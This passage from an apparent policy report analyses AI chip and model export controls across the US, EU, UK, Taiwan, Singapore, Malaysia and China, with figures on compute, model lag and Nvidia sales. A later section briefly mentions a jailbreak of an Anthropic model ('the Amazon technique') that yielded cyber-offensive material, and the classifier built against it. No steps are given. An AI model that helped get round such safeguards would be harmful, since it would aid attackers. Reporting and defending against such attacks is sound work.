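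In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control hacking software by adding "intrusion software" to their control list, but the wording was so broad that security researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. The members did not agree on exemptions until 2017. An entry for AI models that can find software flaws would raise the same problem.

Some members now agree on new controls among themselves, for example on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and each puts them into its own law. This is quicker, but an exporter can no longer assume that two members' lists match.

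### The European Union and Britain

EU Regulation 2021/821 sets one control list for all member states, and the European Commission updates it. In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits. The list has no entry for model weights.

Under the regulation, "export" includes sending software or technology electronically and making it available online to someone outside the EU. This definition would fit closed weights on a server if the EU ever listed them. Renting out computing power normally transfers no listed technology, so a data centre in France can generally serve a Chinese customer without an EU licence. The data centre's chip supplier may still need a US licence under section 744.24.

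The regulation can also apply to unlisted items, including surveillance systems that may help a government repress its people. Commission guidance from 2024 mentions facial recognition, so the regulation can cover an AI product because of how the buyer will use it, whatever its computing power.

EU member states can add items to their export control lists for reasons of public security. In 2023 the Netherlands added advanced chipmaking machines, mainly those from ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography equipment. The Dutch rules restrict China's ability to make AI chips, while the American rules also restrict its ability to buy them.

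The regulation requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Global Sanctions' *EU Enforcement* lists the national penalties, which differ widely. In Denmark, exporting a dual-use item without a licence carries a fine or up to two years in prison. In Luxembourg, the same act is a crime that carries five to ten years in prison and a fine of €25,000 to €1 million.

The EU has harmonised penalties for breaking sanctions but not for ordinary export offences. Denmark now punishes sanctions violations with up to five years in prison, or eight in aggravated cases. A Danish dealer who sends AI servers to Russia, which is under EU sanctions, can therefore face a much longer sentence than one who sends them to China.

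Britain has kept its own version of the EU list since leaving the union. In 2024 it added national entries for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, but the list has no entry for model weights. Ministers can change the list by regulation. Sending controlled technology electronically counts as a transfer. Knowingly evading the controls carries up to ten years in prison and an unlimited fine, though the customs authority can accept a payment instead of prosecuting.

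### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its law protects the know-how behind them much more strictly than the chips themselves. Exporters of "strategic high-tech commodities" need a permit, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Exporting without a permit to a restricted destination carries up to five years in prison. Restricted destinations include Iran and North Korea. China counts as one only for certain chipmaking equipment. For most other unlicensed exports, officials impose fines or suspend the company's right to trade.

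Under Taiwan's National Security Act, by contrast, stealing a "core key technology" for China's benefit carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). These technologies include processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three people under the Act over the most advanced process at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker.

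### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods on the country's own list. Singapore Customs told traders in *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025) that its system follows the multilateral regimes and UN sanctions. A server that only the United States restricts therefore needs no strategic goods permit in Singapore. For listed goods, traders must apply for a permit at least five working days before export, transhipment or transit, according to the agency's *Scope of Control* (2026). Making controlled technology accessible abroad from a computer in Singapore also counts as a transfer.

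In Singapore, the maximum penalty for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act is two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is higher. Singapore Customs' *What are the penalties for offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act?* lists a fine of up to S$200,000 or four times the value for a repeat offence. But the agency can also settle a case for at most S$10,000 per offence, far less than the price of an AI server.

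Singapore has enforced the Act. WorldECR's *Singapore fines company $1.1m for unlicensed drone exports* reports that Hydronav paid about S$1.13 million for two unlicensed exports. Its sales manager paid S$35,000 and a director paid S$45,000.

The AI server prosecutions are for fraud instead. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse three executives of the Aperia group of deceiving Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs puts the maximum sentence at 20 years, ten times the limit for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

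In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies linked to him had bought from Aperia International. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports 41 charges, each carrying up to ten years in prison, a fine of S$500,000, or both. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud, not that he lied to a supplier. This allegation lets prosecutors pursue the next buyer in the chain. The case now involves five people and six companies.

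Fraud can substitute for an export offence because prosecutors need not show that US law applied or that the chips reached China. They still need a false statement and evidence from the supplier who received it. A dealer who hides a Chinese buyer now has to lie to Singapore customs as well, because since April 2025 traders have had to declare the final destination country and not just the address on the invoice (Reed Smith, *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries’ export controls*).

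Singapore responded to the November 2026 US rule by offering to help with American checks while declining to enforce American law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Most of the chips concerned never enter Singapore, so inspectors there can check the invoices for them but would have to look for the hardware elsewhere. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1% of the chips.

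### Malaysia

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit when American AI chips leave the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Data centres need not tell the government who their end users are, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. For comparison, the limit in section 744.24 equals roughly one megawatt of H100 servers per data centre.

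The Malaysian government's account of Megaspeed changed quickly in November. On the 10th, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported its chips. By the 18th, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The government had not announced any charges by early December.

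Johari told data centres to comply with the US rule, but asked how Malaysia could enforce it "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The complaint is fair, since Nvidia and the server makers have better records than Malaysian customs. But Malaysia could collect the names itself by licensing imports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the country is considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has ruled out any condition that would bar Chinese investment.

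Thailand and Indonesia also reacted cautiously. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a Thai vice minister promising closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Indonesian officials had already raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without their AI chips.

### China

China is the main target of other countries' export controls and also has its own. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use goods, technology and services. It also applies when a Chinese citizen or company gives controlled technology to a foreigner, much like the American deemed-export rule.

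If an unlicensed sale is worth at least 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), the exporter loses its illegal gains and is fined five to ten times the sale's value. For smaller sales, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The minimum fine for a large sale is two and a half times the American civil maximum. Serious cases can also lead to prison.

China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China's commerce ministry added several AI methods, including speech synthesis, voice interfaces, automated essay marking and personalised content recommendation. The entries have no performance threshold, so a modest recommendation program can fit the same description as TikTok's. An exporter needs approval before serious negotiations begin and again once there is a contract.

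This gave China a say in the sale of TikTok's American business. When the US and China reached an outline deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of the technology involved.

China went further with Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and the press later reported that officials had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency blocked the purchase under its power to review foreign investment, so the block was not a penalty under export law. The case still suggests that a Chinese AI company cannot escape Beijing's control simply by moving its headquarters.

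China has also copied the idea behind the foreign direct product rule. In October 2025 it announced controls on some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment. Officials would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips or AI research with potential military uses case by case. China suspended the controls the following month, originally for a year, as part of a trade truce with the United States.

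### The systems side by side

| | AI items covered | Electronic transfer and remote access | Who sets thresholds | Maximum for an unauthorised export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips, by TPP | Technology transfers count; large-scale rental can trigger a licence for the chips | BIS | 20 years; civil fine of twice the value |
| European Union | Computers with high 64-bit speed, some advanced circuits, chipmaking equipment | Sending technology or making it available online counts; no general control on renting chips | European Commission; member states can add items | National: 2 years in Denmark, 10 in Luxembourg |
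| United Kingdom | Similar to the EU, with some national entries | Electronic transfers count; no general control on renting chips | Ministers | 10 years and an unlimited fine |
| Taiwan | Listed high-tech goods; extra limits for Huawei and SMIC | Technology transfers count | Economics ministry | 5 years for restricted destinations; 12 for stealing core technology |
| Singapore | Goods on the multilateral lists | Making technology accessible abroad counts; no general control on renting chips | The government, following the multilateral regimes | 2 years and three times the value; 20 years for fraud |
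| Malaysia | Listed goods; US AI chips when they leave | No duty to disclose a data centre's end users | Trade ministry | Prison or a fine |
| China | Certain AI methods, without thresholds | Giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts | Commerce ministry, with other agencies | Ten times the value; prison in serious cases |

The Singapore multiples are for a first offence. No country in the table has a general compute threshold for exporting models.

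### One resale, several laws

Suppose a Singapore company buys H100 servers from a supplier in California and promises to use them itself. It then sells them to a company in Shenzhen for $4 million and ships them from Singapore, with papers that list Malaysia as the final destination.

Under US law this is a reexport to China without a licence. The reseller faces a civil fine of up to $8 million, and its director could go to prison for up to 20 years. But both are in Singapore, where American agents cannot arrest anyone or seize property. The United States can easily punish the Californian supplier, whose only mistake may have been to believe its customer.

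Singapore can punish the reseller directly. The false promise to the supplier may be fraud, and the false destination falls under customs law. An H100 server probably exceeds the 64-bit computing limit, so the reseller may have needed a strategic goods permit. If so, the maximum fine is $12 million, more than the American civil maximum. Singapore and the United States could both punish the reseller for the same sale, because a conviction in one country does not generally prevent a case in the other.

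Malaysia has no case if the servers never arrive there. If they pass through a Malaysian port on the way to China, the reseller also needs a Malaysian permit.

The buyer in Shenzhen has broken US law if it knew about the scheme, but China's Export Control Law does not forbid the import, and China does not extradite its own citizens. The United States can put the company on the Entity List, which makes its next purchase harder.

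Suppose the reseller lies to nobody. It buys B300 servers from another dealer in Singapore who asks no questions, and declares China as the destination. The reseller still commits the same violation of American law, but there is no fraud or false declaration, and the servers fall below the 64-bit limit, so Singapore may have no offence to prosecute. Extradition would also be difficult, since it normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The United States could cut the reseller off from American technology, or wait for its director to travel to a country more willing to cooperate.

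## Do the controls achieve their purpose, and at what cost?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and US export controls probably explain much of that gap. China's best models also trail the best American ones by some months, but it is less certain how much of this lag the controls explain. There is little sign that the controls keep useful AI from the Chinese military.

Supporters give the controls at least four aims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

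- **Slowing China's frontier AI** means that Chinese developers reach a given ability later than they would have without the controls.
- **Denying military use** means that China's armed forces can't get the chips or models they want, however well its civilian companies do.
- **Keeping a US lead** depends on American progress as well as Chinese, so the lead can grow without any slowdown in China.
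- **Preventing misuse** concerns dangerous users anywhere, including criminals in friendly countries.

### Computing power

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which converts each chip's TPP into a number of Nvidia H100s. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and chip sales. It finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese companies' total was a little over 1 million.

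That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs records instead, and estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggled chips, which the group puts at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, could explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. By either estimate, the United States has at least seven times as much AI computing power as China.

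Chinese factories can't yet make up for the chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power.

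Huawei's chip production still depends on foreign parts. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, and about a third of its 2026 chips will use memory that it stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment therefore seem to matter at least as much as the better-known ones on finished chips.

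Some of the evidence is more favourable to China. Epoch AI assumes that the best version of the Ascend 950 will cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips are level on memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for answering users' questions. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, China can train large models without Nvidia, though it still can't train many of them at once.

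The controls limit how many large AI models China can train, and how many people can use them, more than they prevent it from training any single one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the capacity of Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But at 40% of peak speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlled model weights, in about five weeks. Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower in practice.

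### How many months behind?

Estimates of the lag between Chinese and American models range from about one month to 18, mostly because they measure different things.

The smallest estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models are given as percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top models has "closed almost completely", based partly on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model led by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, though the votes reflect everyday questions more than the hard tasks that worry governments.

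ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These figures suggest that Chinese models are catching up on popular tests, but they can't be converted into a time lag.

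Other researchers directly estimate how far Chinese models lag in time. They combine many tests in one statistical model that gives each AI model an ability score and each test a difficulty. They then find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI keeps such an index. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), used a similar method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including some tests that developers could not have seen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* gives DeepSeek's own estimate. The blogger scaling01 (2026) compared two indexes for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

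| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | The best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own paper | DeepSeek V4 | About 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's method, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

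The last index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is very good. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It estimates that the odds of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solving a given task are about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4. The best estimate seems to be that Chinese models lagged American ones by five to eight months on broad tests in the first half of 2026.

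According to scaling01, the length of programming task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a model eight months behind can complete tasks only about a quarter as long. Comparing only released models may understate the American lead. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

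### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers mostly agree that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that China trails the US by six to 18 months. He blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent, according to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026). TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that he said DeepSeek can support only models with around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant active parameters, because DeepSeek V4 has far more in total.

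In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had also named US chip controls as a constraint. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that, after the November rule on remote access, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

These speakers know their business better than any outside analyst, but they have reasons to stress the shortage. Liang was talking to people who might pay for more chips. An analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the January speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy from Nvidia. Still, companies rarely like to tell investors that growth will slow, so the November warnings are fairly good evidence that the controls hurt them.

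### Why the controls may not explain the lag

Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models begins in 2023, but the first broad chip controls date from October 2022. The comparison therefore has no data from before the controls, and it can't show how far behind Chinese models would have been without them.

Several other changes at the same time also affected China's AI progress, some helping and others hindering it. Smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's computing power, hide part of the controls' effect, as do the foreign chip parts that Huawei stockpiled before the rules tightened. Distillation helps Chinese developers catch up by an unknown amount. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links a possible lag of up to nine months to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

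A Chinese start-up might own fewer chips than OpenAI even if Nvidia could sell to it freely, because it would have less money to spend. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI in the United States was 23 times China's. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chan, who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, attributed the shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital.

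A rough calculation suggests that computing power alone doesn't explain how far China lags behind the United States. Epoch AI's older estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the only difference were that the United States has seven times as much computing power, China would need nearly three halvings, or about 23 months, to catch up. The measured lag is less than half that. The 23-month figure is only rough, because national totals are a poor guide to how much computing power one developer uses for one model. But Chinese developers evidently make up a good deal of the difference by using chips efficiently, concentrating them on fewer projects and learning from American models. DeepSeek V4, for example, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared prices.

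The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese frontier AI by months rather than years. They may have done more to limit how many people and companies can use Chinese models at once, which the comparisons of the models' abilities don't measure.

### Military use

There is much less evidence on military use. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Nvidia says the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Even if that is true of direct sales, it doesn't rule out resale, and procurement records show purchases by blacklisted universities.

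An army also needs far fewer chips than an AI company. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, the best Chinese open model. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits each, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100 chips apiece. A military laboratory that wants to use the model to plan logistics or sort satellite images therefore needs a few dozen chips, and China has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

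Chip controls could still limit military work that needs huge amounts of computing power, such as training a specialised model from scratch or running thousands of agents. They could also slow the development of civilian models that the military uses. But a slower civilian industry is only indirect evidence that the controls limit military capability, and the controls can't plausibly keep small quantities of chips from a determined army.

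### What happened when Nvidia could sell

Jensen Huang has argued for years that selling to China serves American interests. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software stay dependent on them, and their money pays for American research. If the United States refuses to sell, Huawei gets the customers, income and experience.

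Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The think tank IFP disputed the claim about dependence in a paper that opposed selling a newer Nvidia chip, the B30A. It argued that Huawei can't make enough chips to take over the market anyway, and that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells.

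Sales of Nvidia's H200 in China were a partial test for both sides. They started slowly after the United States eased its licensing policy in January, though US licensing was apparently no longer the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips, and it gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent only conditional permission to buy a certain number, according to Egypt Independent. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

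Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and didn't say whether they would resume.

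When Nvidia could not sell its weaker H20 chip in China in 2025, Huawei overtook it as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. This supports Huang's warning about losing the market, but allowing sales did not reverse Huawei's gains. In September 2026 DeepSeek, which had permission to buy H200s, was planning to train more of its models on Huawei chips, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Beijing's interference with purchases is also close to what IFP predicted. The best remaining argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips is software. Chinese chips run on tools that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. That preference gives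 Nvidia customers, but it has not persuaded China's government to rely on Western chips.

*Research money.* The best quarter brought Nvidia $2.4 billion, about 7% of its $33.8 billion in data centre computing revenue for one quarter of mid-2025. The income is useful, but Nvidia hardly needs it to fund research while it sells nearly every advanced chip it can get made. The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips, which Nvidia had to route through the United States. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, it raised about $600 million.

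Legal chip sales give China more of its scarcest input, computing power. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. These calculate as fast as 80,000 H100s and have better memory, so one quarter of legal sales could have given China about as much computing power as the whole Horinger data centre. That is a significant transfer, but it is less than 3% of the three million chips that opponents feared, and about an eighth of the median estimate for smuggling. The sales can't explain why Chinese models did so well in June and July, because most of the chips arrived later. Their effect, if any, should appear in models released in 2027.

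Opponents of selling chips to China have the stronger argument so far, mainly because sales were supposed to make China dependent on American chips and there is little sign of that dependence. Their own main prediction remains untested, though, because it concerned sales on a scale that never happened. The strongest argument against them is about the longer term. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the new restrictions reduce China's access to chips now but also give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 even if it meets its targets, assuming the controls on lithography machines hold.

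### Did the June order on models reduce any risk?

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was instead meant to prevent misuse. It could reduce risk only by keeping a capability from someone who would have misused it and could not get it elsewhere.

Anthropic found that older and rival models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, which is the best evidence against a large benefit. The best evidence for guarding such models in general came a month later, from a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks such as writing exploits. A hacker therefore could not simply download an equal of the best closed models, so keeping those models away from attackers had some benefit. This doesn't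 show that the June order was the right way to do it, since the known jailbreak yielded little.

The order also harmed safety, because the trusted organisations using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for two weeks. Any flaws they would have found in that time stayed open a little longer. A delay could have made up for this if government agencies used the time to strengthen their own systems.

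Anthropic's new classifier against the Amazon technique was one benefit that outlasted the order. The company could have built it without an export control, but the shutdown gave it a very strong reason to hurry. The order did less about China. Moonshot still announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after access to Fable 5 returned, and if the White House is right that Moonshot had used Fable to build it, the interruption did not prevent that either.

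### What the controls cost

*Lost sales.* In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, equal to about 12% of its data centre computing revenue for the quarter. The lasting loss is smaller, because Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to customers elsewhere, and factory capacity not used for China can make chips for others. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast in November 2026. If Nvidia would otherwise have repeated the previous quarter's Chinese sales, it is giving up nearly $10 billion a year, though it hasn't said that the controls are the reason.

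Companies rarely list spending on export compliance separately in their accounts, so any total would be a guess. A large seller's spending should be modest relative to its sales. Fifty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than half a percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales in a single quarter. A reseller with ten employees has to make many of the same checks without a legal department, and may find it cheaper to turn foreign customers away.

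The controls on chipmaking equipment appear to limit Chinese chip production the most, but they also depend most on other countries. The MATCH Act in the defence bill would apply US rules to allied companies if their governments did not adopt similar ones. McGuire, who supports the act, says it would ban the Dutch company ASML from exporting any immersion lithography machines to China, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools it still sells there. The Dutch government has objected. If the United States imposes its rules anyway, it may tighten this control but make allies less willing to help with later ones.

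China can also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. It would have more to lose than the United States from a full break between them, since Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in the chip supply chain. That difference gives the United States some reassurance but does little to reassure the countries caught between the two.

Malaysian data centres with many Chinese tenants may lose customers through no fault of their own. The June order also cut off foreign users and staff whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

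Such interruptions also affect what customers buy next. The Information Technology Industry Council told Congress in September that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology is harmful. The trade group was lobbying against chip tracking and has an interest in fewer rules. But a bank in Paris that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a second supplier, and Washington can't switch off a Chinese open-weight model running on the bank's own servers. If many customers make the same choice, a control meant to protect the American lead will have reduced American developers' market share.
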